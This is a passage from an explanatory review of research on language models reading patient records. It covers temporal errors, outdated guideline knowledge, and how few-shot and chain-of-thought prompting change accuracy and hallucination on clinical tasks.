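In the progress-note task, the researchers varied how many earlier notes the model received. The table shows how closely each of the three models matched the doctor's wording, measured by ROUGE-L score out of 100.

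| Earlier progress notes supplied | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| Previous day only | 26.1 | 33.2 | 20.7 |
| All previous days | 23.3 | 32.4 | 21.6 |

Adding the previous day's note helped every model, but adding the rest of the history helped only Qwen, and by less than one point. Kruse and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with longer histories, but there are two other likely causes. Doctors often copy yesterday's plan into today's note, so a model that does the same will match their wording without reasoning about time. Also, the inputs with all previous notes averaged 6,875 tokens, while Mistral accepts about 4,000 and Llama3 about 8,000, so the whole history did not always fit in either model's input.

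The models also seem to have made little use of time order. When the researchers shuffled the tables of measurements and treatments in the discharge task, the summaries scored slightly better than with the correct order. Kruse's team points out that patients are usually stable just before discharge, so the order may matter little at that stage. A stay with several reversals, such as a drug stopped and later restarted, would be a better test.

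The study's clearest evidence of time errors comes from an emergency physician's review of ten pairs of discharge summaries by Qwen. In each pair, Qwen wrote one summary from the full input and the other from retrieved passages. With both methods, it failed to discard outdated or disproven diagnoses. The review wasn't designed to measure how often this happened.

An invented example shows how a disproven diagnosis can survive. On Monday, a doctor writes "Likely pulmonary embolism, starting heparin", meaning a suspected blood clot in the lung and a drug to treat it. On Tuesday, a scan shows no clot and a colleague stops the heparin. To summarize this correctly, a model has to:

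1. connect Monday's sentence to its date, which may appear only at the top of the note;
2. recognize that "likely" expresses a suspicion;
3. connect Tuesday's scan to that suspicion, even if the radiologist writes only "no filling defect", the technical term for a clear scan;
4. conclude that the patient had no embolism and no longer needs heparin for it.

If the model misses the third step, it may write "pulmonary embolism, on heparin", and every word of that will appear in the record. The third step also takes medical knowledge, because a model that doesn't know what a filling defect is can't connect the scan to the clot. The model must also know how illnesses usually develop to judge whether one has ended when no note records it. Pneumonia in 2021 has almost certainly cleared up by 2023, but type 2 diabetes probably hasn't. An error in time order can therefore result from a gap in medical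 knowledge.

Medication started before admission causes similar errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to build timelines from mental health records. Human reviewers found 608 time errors in its output for 52 notes, with at least one error in 50 of the notes. In 151 cases, the system dated a drug to the hospital stay although the patient had been taking it before admission. A reader could easily think that the hospital had started the drug.

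A model judge flagged almost the same number of errors, 602, but many were different. It missed 169 of the 175 cases in which the system had wrongly dated an earlier drug or a lasting fact about the patient to the hospital stay. A hospital that relied on such a judge would miss most of the errors that make past treatment look current.

### Where knowledge is still missing

Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion from Jullien's team. After a pilot review of errors made by a model with 8 billion parameters, they had eleven doctors examine 75 exam answers and the reasoning behind them. They found that the main problem was limited medical knowledge, not faulty logic. But the problems they describe include overlooking parts of the patient's history and giving too much weight to isolated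 details, which many researchers would call failures of comprehension or reasoning. They also give no counts, and only one doctor reviewed each answer.

Their training experiment suggests that knowledge and reasoning both matter. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on exam questions and answers averaged 51.6% on three sets of exam questions in three languages. Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised this to 54.3%, and basing that reasoning on medical articles from Wikipedia raised it to 56.7%.

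Rare diseases are a plausible weak point, because models learn poorly what rarely appears in their training data, but there is little direct evidence from patient records. In the prediction task Kruse's team ran, Qwen failed to identify a single patient who would be diagnosed with celiac disease or lupus. Its accuracy on celiac disease was still 96.05%, slightly below the 96.54% it would have reached by answering "no" every time. But it also missed nearly all cases of high cholesterol and high blood pressure, which are common. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's tendency to answer "no" than of what it knows about rare diseases.

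One of Jullien's items illustrates the problem better. A 52-year-old man has had a blocked, crusty nose, fatigue and muscle pain for several months, and the model must decide whether he needs urgent evaluation. The expected answer is yes, because he might have granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. The models did not identify this possibility. Jullien's team calls this a reasoning failure, but it could equally be a failure of recall, since a model may recognize a rare disease by name and still fail to identify it from the symptoms.

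The evidence on changed guidelines is much stronger. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that differ between two versions of a guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose either of the other two wrong answers only 2.9% of the time, so its wrong recommendations were usually outdated ones.

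Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more authors have cited them. The models did even worse when asked what an older guideline had recommended. That matters for long records because a reader needs to know what was standard in 2012 to understand a treatment from that year.

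*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models and found outdated medical knowledge in all of them. The test included 512 questions whose answers had changed over time. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how outdated knowledge could cause harm. In 2025, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A model with older knowledge might still suggest the drug and delay a better treatment.

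Outdated knowledge can also distort the tests. A medical expert who checked 150 MediQAl questions found seven whose answers were outdated under newer guidelines. A model that gives the current answer to one of these questions is marked wrong.

Giving a model the new guideline solves only part of the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 changes. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the new recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%.

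Missing knowledge can't explain that gap, because the new text was in the prompt. Full application is a strict standard, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time, so many of the failures were incomplete answers that were still medically sound. But when two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, chosen to include many difficult cases, they judged 144 to be incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

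Zeng and colleagues also changed the prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small model, to tell it to prioritize the revised evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But the share that fully applied the new recommendation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. The instruction made the model somewhat less likely to repeat old advice but barely improved its ability to work out everything the new advice required.

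## What few-shot prompting changes

In the test of updated guidelines, telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence barely changed how fully it applied that evidence. When an instruction isn't enough, the usual next step is to add solved examples, which show the model a good answer instead of describing one.

### What a model takes from solved examples

Few-shot examples, such as the invented warfarin and latex cases in the few-shot version of the metformin question, can set the form of an answer but can't add facts about the patient. They can also imply a procedure. The warfarin case, for instance, implies that the model should look for a decision and discount lists copied after it. An example can also include a general medical fact, such as the eGFR below which doctors should not give metformin.

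Few-shot prompting most clearly changes the format of a model's answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on two sets of math problems. On one set, the prompt without examples scored highest once the team corrected an error in the scoring software. The software had taken the last number in each output as the answer, but models without examples often put theirs inside a box command, as the prompt required. This had made examples seem to help. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, so its answers apparently depended little on their content. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, did solve more problems with examples.

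Examples help more with clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Adding five randomly chosen examples raised the overall score of 91 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100, the highest score in the study. Scores on tasks that involve extracting items from text rose substantially, probably because the rules for these tasks are partly arbitrary. Datasets might differ on whether "denies chest pain" counts as a mention of chest pain, and a solved case shows the model which rule applies.

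These scores measure agreement with existing labels, not hallucination. Some of the gain came from models that had trouble producing valid answers, such as Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model that rose from 14.2 to 33.1. Scores on question answering and summarization, the tasks closest to what a doctor would ask for, were only around 20.

### When the wrong things carry over

A model can also learn from its examples to add unsupported facts. Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 five doctor-written example summaries, then had it summarize short hospital-course sections for patients. Its 20 summaries contained 14 unsupported or wrong facts in total, compared with 9 without examples. The doctors' summaries averaged almost three facts each that the hospital-course section didn't contain. When the researchers removed these facts from the examples, GPT-4's count fell to 8.

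With 20 summaries per version, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the team calls the drop from 14 to 8 marginal. Even the cleaned examples were barely better than no examples. Prompts with examples also produced slightly shorter summaries that left out slightly more key facts, 0.93 to 0.97 per summary compared with 0.82 without examples.

A more serious problem is that a detail from an example may end up in the answer. The best evidence comes from math and science problems. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. The examples for each problem were the most similar solved problems from a large collection, with high-quality reasoning included. Accuracy fell for every model. On a math competition, one example lowered it by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science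 questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%.

The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model copied this step into a problem about divisibility by 22, which required checking other conditions.

The same mistake in the metformin question might produce "No, cardiology stopped it in 2020." The "no" would be right, but the clinic and year would belong to the warfarin patient. This is a faithfulness error, and a doctor who searched the record for the 2020 decision would not find it. With a different example, the answer itself could also be wrong.

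An example about another patient with diabetes and kidney disease is more relevant than one about a broken wrist, but because the patients are similar, the model can more easily confuse the example's drugs, doses and dates with the real patient's. Competing text caused the same kind of error in the long-input tests, where models often gave the answer to a neighboring math problem.

Wang and colleagues reduced the harm by removing the example before the final answer. The model wrote its reasoning with the example in view, then answered from the question and that reasoning alone. This was better than ordinary one-example prompting but worse than using no example. In a longer procedure that worked better, the model compared the example problem with the new one, wrote down which strategy might transfer, and solved the new problem without seeing the example's reasoning. GPT-4.1's score on the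 math competition rose from 34% to 48%.

### The cost in length

A complete example for a question about a record contains another patient's whole record, along with the question and answer. If each record has L tokens and the prompt includes k examples, the input has about (k + 1) × L tokens. For a 40,000-token record and three examples:

- the examples add 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 tokens;
- the whole input is 160,000 tokens, of which the real patient's record makes up a quarter.

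At Stanford, most ChatEHR queries involved at least 120,000 tokens, so adding three full examples of the same length would bring the input to 480,000 or more. That is too long for a model with a 128,000-token window. A model with a larger window can accept it, but a hospital that pays by the token would pay four times as much for the input.

The added text also takes attention weight away from the real record. If it scores about the same as the record's irrelevant parts, the sentence that answers the question needs a score about 1.4 higher to keep its share of the weight, because exp(1.4) is roughly 4. Other patients' medication lists would probably score higher than ordinary irrelevant text.

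Shortening the examples avoids most of this. The warfarin and latex cases together take fewer than 100 tokens. But someone has already picked out the three relevant lines for the warfarin example, so it shows the model how to weigh them but not how to find them among sixty notes, which may be the harder task in a long record.

Designers made this trade-off when context windows were much smaller. *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The model accepted 8,192 tokens, and the team reserved 2,000 for the output. The prompt included as many example notes as would fit, up to three, but not the conversations behind them. The team instructed GPT-4 to use the notes "to decide the structure of the clinical note". This is a reasonable use of a shortened example, since a finished note shows its headings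 and style but not how its author chose what to include.

### Medprompt and the arrival of reasoning models

The best-known success of few-shot prompting in medicine is Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, developed at Microsoft for GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for a large set of practice questions with known answers. Software discards every case in which it reaches the wrong answer.
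2. For each new question, a search picks the five practice questions closest in meaning.
3. GPT-4 receives these five with their reasoning, then reasons about the new question and answers it.
4. The software repeats the third step five times with the answer options in a different order, and the most common answer wins.

On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that combines examples, written reasoning and voting. In earlier work, it scored 81.4% with five fixed examples. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and examples and voting added 2.2 points each, though these gains depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the components. GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples used its own reasoning (86.9%) than when they used reasoning written by clinicians (83.8%).

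Little of this carries over directly to patient records. Medprompt needs a stock of solved questions, and its voting step needs a fixed set of answer options. For free text, Nori and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that most resembles the others, but they did not test this. In *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025) argue that performance on unstructured text without examples matters more in clinical work, and note that there is much less data on it.

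Reasoning models soon made Medprompt unnecessary on the exams it was built for. A follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 96.0% on the same licensing questions with no examples. Adding five examples significantly lowered its score. Across a wider set of medical exams, examples lowered scores slightly on average, while voting still raised them on every exam.

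Other tests of reasoning models are mixed. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had perfect accuracy without examples and scored between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the rules of the altered world. By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that several smaller DeepSeek reasoning models usually did best on a math competition with one example, though further examples often made them less accurate. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy reportedly rose by 467%, but because no score can exceed 100%, its baseline must have been below 18%, and much of the gain may come from a poor starting prompt.

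In the clinical tasks run by Wu and colleagues, however, examples raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 44.2 to 51.4. The results probably differ because an exam question states everything the model needs, including the form of the answer, whereas a clinical labeling task often has unstated rules that better reasoning can't recover. A current reasoning model may therefore benefit from examples when a hospital has its own conventions, but probably not when the question is already clear.

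### Past mistakes as examples

The most direct test on hospital records is *Med-HEAL*, in which Liao and colleagues used the 962 questions in EHRNoteQA, which are about discharge summaries totaling at most 7,000 tokens per patient. To collect mistakes, the team first had BioMistral-7B, a medical model, answer every question in free text. GPT-4o judged 348 of the answers wrong, and it agreed with the majority of three medical students on 94 of 100 sampled answers. BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly when the patient had one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three.

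The researchers then tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each fifth of the questions took a turn supplying the examples while the rest served as the test. For each test question, a search found an example whose discharge summary was most similar to the patient's. The prompt included a correct answer, a wrong answer with its correction, or one example of each kind. Judging by the published wording, the prompt contained the example's question and answer but not the discharge summary they were based on.

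In the self-critique version, the model first answers without examples, then reviews its answer for the most important error. If it finds one, it writes a new answer from a prompt that includes the error and a solved example, then checks the new answer. It keeps the original if it found no error or if the new answer seems worse.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

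| Prompt | BioMistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.8 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 92.4 |
| Correct example | 52.2 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistake with correction | 49.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Both kinds of example | 48.4 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 93.0 |
| Chain of thought, evidence first | 52.9 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 93.7 |
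| Chain of thought, answer first | 52.7 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Self-critique with example | 50.8 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |

Examples alone never raised a model's score by more than 0.7 points. BioMistral's score fell by up to 5.4 points, possibly because its context window holds only about 4,000 tokens and a long discharge summary can fill most of it. Showing models a mistake was no better than showing them a good answer.

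The chain-of-thought prompts also did little. One was an instruction to extract evidence and then answer, and the other was to answer and then explain. Qwen3 gained up to 1.9 points, while Llama lost 2.6 with the evidence-first version. Answering first worked as well or better for most models, and an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, so the small gains are weak evidence that the written steps helped. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 may also have reasoned before answering in both versions.

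Self-critique raised the scores of four models by 1.0 to 5.0 points and lowered BioMistral's by 3.0. Liao and colleagues attribute BioMistral's failure partly to its medical training. When prompted to find its own errors, the medically trained model often produced unrelated medical facts.

A separate set of results, corrected for GPT-4o's judging errors, reports gains for all five models, from 1.2 points for Qwen2.5 to 9.0 for DeepSeek. Three of the gains were statistically significant. The correction is:

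corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − 0.154) / 0.80

Here 0.154 is the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted, and 0.80 is the difference between that and the share of correct answers it accepted (0.954). The formula makes every difference 25% larger but can't turn a loss into a gain. Yet BioMistral loses 3.0 points in the table above and gains 2.3 in the corrected results, so the two sets probably come from different runs. BioMistral's zero-shot accuracy also differed by ten points between the collection of mistakes (63.8%) and the comparison (53.8%). This difference is twice the largest gain in the table, so the results support a modest benefit at most.

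It is also unclear how much the example contributes to that benefit, because the comparison doesn't include self-critique without an example. The contribution is probably small, since examples did almost nothing without self-critique.

The full procedure took about two to four times as long as a single answer. On a workstation with one graphics card, the time per question rose from about 5 seconds to 17 for Qwen2.5, and from 10–15 seconds to 38 for Qwen3. For GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, it rose from about 4 seconds to 12.

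### Style and accuracy in radiology reports

*Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether examples improve what a model says and how it says it, which a multiple-choice score can't distinguish. The study used 300 Chinese reports on patients with known or suspected lung cancer, 100 each from CT, ultrasound and PET-CT scans. Nine models wrote the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report, from the radiologist's findings. The prompts contained zero, one or three randomly chosen example reports. Most of the models date from January 2024, but the team ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October.

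Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated the five commercial models' impressions from 1 to 5 without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. The table shows the published ratings averaged across models, for prompts with no examples and prompts with three. The PET-CT column leaves out ERNIE Bot because some prompts exceeded its 2,000-character input limit.

| Rating | CT | Ultrasound | PET-CT |
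|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 2.15 → 3.68 | 2.10 → 3.75 | 2.85 → 3.05 |
| Resemblance to a radiologist's style | 2.63 → 3.68 | 2.58 → 3.71 | 2.66 → 2.90 |
| Correctness | 3.96 → 4.15 | 3.71 → 4.03 | 3.48 → 3.50 |
| Completeness | 4.70 → 4.67 | 4.38 → 4.39 | 3.95 → 3.87 |

On CT and ultrasound, examples improved conciseness and style far more than correctness, and completeness hardly changed. Some individual scores fell, which the averages don't show. On PET-CT reports, which have the longest text, Tongyi Qianwen's correctness fell from 3.73 to 3.55 and its completeness from 3.87 to 3.52, while its conciseness rose. A model that imitates short impressions may leave out findings that a longer answer would have included.

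The automatic scores made the examples look much more useful than the correctness ratings did. With three examples, Claude's score for word overlap with the radiologist's ultrasound impressions (ROUGE-L) rose from 0.315 to 0.561, while its correctness rating rose from 3.58 to 4.00. The radiologist's impressions were short, so any prompt that shortened the output was likely to raise the overlap, and a hospital that chose its prompt by such scores would mostly be selecting for style.

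Examples sometimes caused outright failures in the open models. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, repeated itself in 3% of ultrasound impressions without examples and in 25% with three. When given three examples, ChatGLM wrote no impression for 15% of the ultrasound reports, usually because it copied the findings it was supposed to summarize. It had no such failures without examples.

### Choosing examples for the invented patient

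Examples are most likely to help with errors caused by misunderstanding the task. If a model writes "no known drug allergies" because summaries usually contain that phrase, the latex case gives it a better phrase to use when the record doesn't mention allergies. If it adds typical follow-up advice to a summary, examples without such advice may discourage this, as the cleaned summaries did slightly for GPT-4.

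Errors in reading the record are harder to fix with few-shot examples. A model that misses the kidney clinic's note will still miss it, and long examples make that more likely. The warfarin case may lead it to give less weight to copied lists, but only after it has found the note that records the decision.

The choice of cases matters too. Neither the warfarin nor the latex case ends in "yes", so a model that imitated them could answer both questions about the invented patient correctly without reading the notes. Imitating them would be dangerous if a doctor had restarted the drug or recorded a rash after amoxicillin. A safer set would add a patient whose notes show a drug stopped and later restarted, and another whose allergy appears in a single old note. A hospital would have to test the model on patients of all four kinds, and count wrong answers separately for each, to find out whether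 it had learned to check the record.

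## What chain-of-thought prompting changes

Short examples show a model what a good answer looks like, but not how to find the right note among sixty. Chain-of-thought prompting addresses the search more directly because the model writes down what it found before it answers. Studies disagree on whether this helps. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered most models' scores in the largest study of clinical text, but it usually reduced hallucination in a study built on medical exam questions.

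### How written steps help and how they hurt

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces the next token. Some questions need several lookups, each depending on the one before. To report the patient's kidney function on the day the clinic stopped metformin, a model has to find the decision, read its date and then find the eGFR for that date. Once the model has written the date down, the next lookup can use it.

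Mathematical results support this account up to a point. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, summarizes several of them. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably combine two lookups over n items once

H(d + 1)p < n log n

where H is the number of attention calculations the layer runs in parallel, d is the length of the number lists it works with, and p is their numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve in one go. But Peng's team also showed that the number of steps needed for a long chain of lookups grows with n. Real models stack many layers, and a proof that the right steps would help doesn't mean that a model will write them.

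An early mistake can also mislead the model. The table shows two invented chains of reasoning about whether the patient takes metformin now.

| Step | A chain that helps | A chain that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 2019 list includes metformin. | A 2019 list includes metformin. |
| 2 | In 2023 the kidney clinic stops metformin because eGFR is 25. | In 2023 the kidney clinic lowers the metformin dose because eGFR is 25. |
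| 3 | Two later lists include metformin, but no note records a restart. | Two later lists include metformin, which fits a lower dose. |
| 4 | The patient does not take metformin now. | The patient takes metformin at a lower dose. |

The second chain contains one misreading, in step 2, and the rest follows from it. The misreading also makes the copied lists look like confirmation. The clinic's note is still in the input, so the model could correct itself, but the prompt doesn't require it to. Each added step is another chance for an error, as is each added claim in a summary.

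An invented fact can do the same to the penicillin question. Suppose the model begins with "The patient took amoxicillin in 2021 without a reaction", although no note says so. It can then sensibly conclude that the patient tolerates penicillins. A bare "not allergic" would be just as unsupported, but a doctor might find it easier to doubt.

### Lower scores on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on the 87 tasks in BRIDGE, the collection that several of the same researchers had used to test few-shot examples. Each input is a text such as a clinical note or a patient's query. One prompt asked for the answer in a set format without any explanation. The other asked the model to work step by step and write a detailed analysis before the result. The scoring software used only the final answer.

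With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower. Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than one point. The table shows overall scores out of 100 for some of the best models and for the model with the largest gain. Some changes differ slightly from the difference between the scores shown because of rounding.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Change in points | Relative change |
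|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 | −3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 | −4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 | −8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 | +6.3% |

BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost 9.6 points, almost half its score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models withstand chain-of-thought prompting better, but this depends on measuring the loss as a percentage. The top fifth of models lost 5.8% of their scores on average and the bottom fifth 9.9%. In points, going by the published scores, the top fifth lost more, about 2.4 on average compared with less than 2 for the bottom fifth. Weak models lost a larger percentage mainly because their scores were lower to begin with. The paper also reports a nearly perfect linear relationship between strength and loss (R² = 0.973),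 but the line was fitted to five group averages, which hide large differences within each group.

### Length, medical terms and invented facts

Wu and colleagues sorted four models' answers on each task into ten groups by the length of the written reasoning, then compared the two prompts on the same cases to find out when chain-of-thought prompting does most harm. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% in the shortest group to 15% in the longest, and the loss of Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, grew from about 5% to 22%.

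The team's explanation is that errors accumulate in longer chains. On the same cases, scores with the answer-only prompt fell much less as the step-by-step reasoning got longer, so difficulty that affects both prompts equally can't account for the full drop. The comparison doesn't rule out difficulty that affects only the step-by-step prompt. For example, a case with thirty drugs to extract calls for a long analysis and also gives the model more opportunities to change a drug's wording before answering.

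A second analysis measured how closely the reasoning kept to the input. Software listed the medical concepts in each and calculated:

- overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either
- coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the input

Suppose a note mentions diabetes, metformin, kidney disease and eGFR, and the reasoning mentions diabetes, metformin and hypertension. Two of the five distinct concepts appear in both, so overlap is 2/5. The reasoning mentions two of the note's four concepts, so coverage is 2/4. As overlap and coverage rose, scores rose and the step-by-step prompt lowered them by less. Scores with the answer-only prompt also rose, even though the model wrote no reasoning there, so some of the pattern must come from easier cases. Reasoning can also mention all the right concepts and still misread the note, as in the chain that wrongly keeps the patient on metformin.

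The reasoning before wrong answers also tended to contain more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. The researchers had removed every word that also appeared in the input, so the model had introduced these terms itself.

OpenAI's o3 model graded the reasoning that four models wrote for three tasks built from MIMIC records. One task was to predict whether a patient would die, and the other two were to make a diagnosis. The table shows the share of reasoning traces with each kind of error.

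| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 and agreed with about 97% of o3's hallucination flags. Few flags were therefore false alarms, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how many hallucinations o3 missed. The expert also noticed cases where a model treated a past condition as current. An emergency physician found the same error in the discharge summaries that Kruse and colleagues tested.

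GPT-4o put an unsupported or medically false statement into about one reasoning chain in thirteen, and the other three models into about one in four. These rates don't show that the prompt causes hallucination, because an answer without reasoning has no chain to grade for comparison.

### Other reasons for a lower score

Some of the losses in this study may have little to do with reasoning. Question answering and summarization are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. For extraction tasks, the model must reproduce an item with all its attributes. A model that writes a paragraph of analysis and then returns "low-dose aspirin" may get no credit if the expected answer is "aspirin, 81 mg, daily".

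A model may also fail to give a usable answer. In their analysis of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues included only models that gave a valid response to the step-by-step prompt more than 90% of the time, which implies that some models did not. A hospital would care about these failures, but it could fix many of them with better software.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. The main results come from one pair of prompts, but the team also tried four other pairs on four strong open models. Every model lost between 1.2 and 3.4 points with every pair. But all five step-by-step prompts were general, such as one with an instruction to reason "like a clinical expert". The team did not test task-specific instructions, such as the one in the chain-of-thought prompt for the metformin question to list every mention of a drug with its date.

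Another problem is that models often reason even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured this on mathematics and logic problems. They obtained direct answers either by asking for the final answer only or by beginning the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. On school math, 29 open models wrote longer answers a third of the time even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances".

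When a model reasons without being told to, a test can miss most of the benefit of chain of thought. On competition math, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than when simply asked for an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer without reasoning. Tests of few-shot prompting have the same weakness. In Ariel's study, five school math examples that gave answers without reasoning seemed to lower accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to reason, and to raise it by 2.9 points when they weren't. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning on their own.

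Wu's answer-only prompt asked for just the answer but did not prevent models from reasoning first, so some may have reasoned in both conditions. The reasoning models in the study, such as DeepSeek-R1, did. This would make any benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is, but it would not turn a benefit into a loss, so the lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting still need another explanation.

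### Fewer hallucinations on Med-HALT

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. In the revised version of their paper, chain of thought reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons and raised Gemini-2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating more than three-quarters of its errors. Wu's nearly identical figure of 86.3% is the share of models that got worse with chain of thought.

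The tests come from *Med-HALT* (2023), a benchmark designed to measure hallucination in medical answers.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| False confidence | Judge whether a randomly suggested answer to a medical question is correct, and explain why |
| None of the above | Recognize that none of the listed options is correct |
| Fake questions | Recognize that a medical question is nonsense |
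| Four memory tests | Give the title or web link of a research article from its abstract, title, link or catalog number |

In the first version of the paper, Kim's team added "Let's think step by step" to each question. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%, so the scoring does little to encourage a model to admit uncertainty.

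None of the seven tests includes a patient's record. *CuraView* also criticizes Med-HALT for having no way to check a statement against a particular patient. The tests mostly measure factuality errors. Two of them, "none of the above" and "fake questions", resemble the penicillin question because the model has to notice that something is missing or wrong. But it does so from medical knowledge, whereas the penicillin question requires searching sixty notes.

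Kim and colleagues also had doctors check models' work on patient cases. The estimate that 64% to 72% of remaining errors involved causal or temporal reasoning comes from this audit. According to the paper's first version, seven annotators with medical training read models' answers about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% for the order of events and 18.7% for laboratory results. The reasoning model o1 had a rate of 0.25% for both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well.

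The annotators often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on its risk. Some marked omissions as hallucinations, such as a timeline that left out a patient's earlier stomach surgery. The cases were edited for publication, so they are cleaner than hospital notes, and they have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. The published description doesn't compare answers with and without chain of thought, so the audit is evidence of which errors models make, and the claim that the prompt helps depends on Med-HALT.

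### Exam questions and messy notes

Both studies tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, so a difference in models can't fully explain their opposite results. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. An exam question gives the relevant facts in a paragraph, and the model has to connect them with medical knowledge, which takes reasoning steps. In an extraction task, the answer is already in the text, and the model has to find it and copy it exactly. Reasoning steps add little to extraction and give the model a chance to reword, drop or add something.

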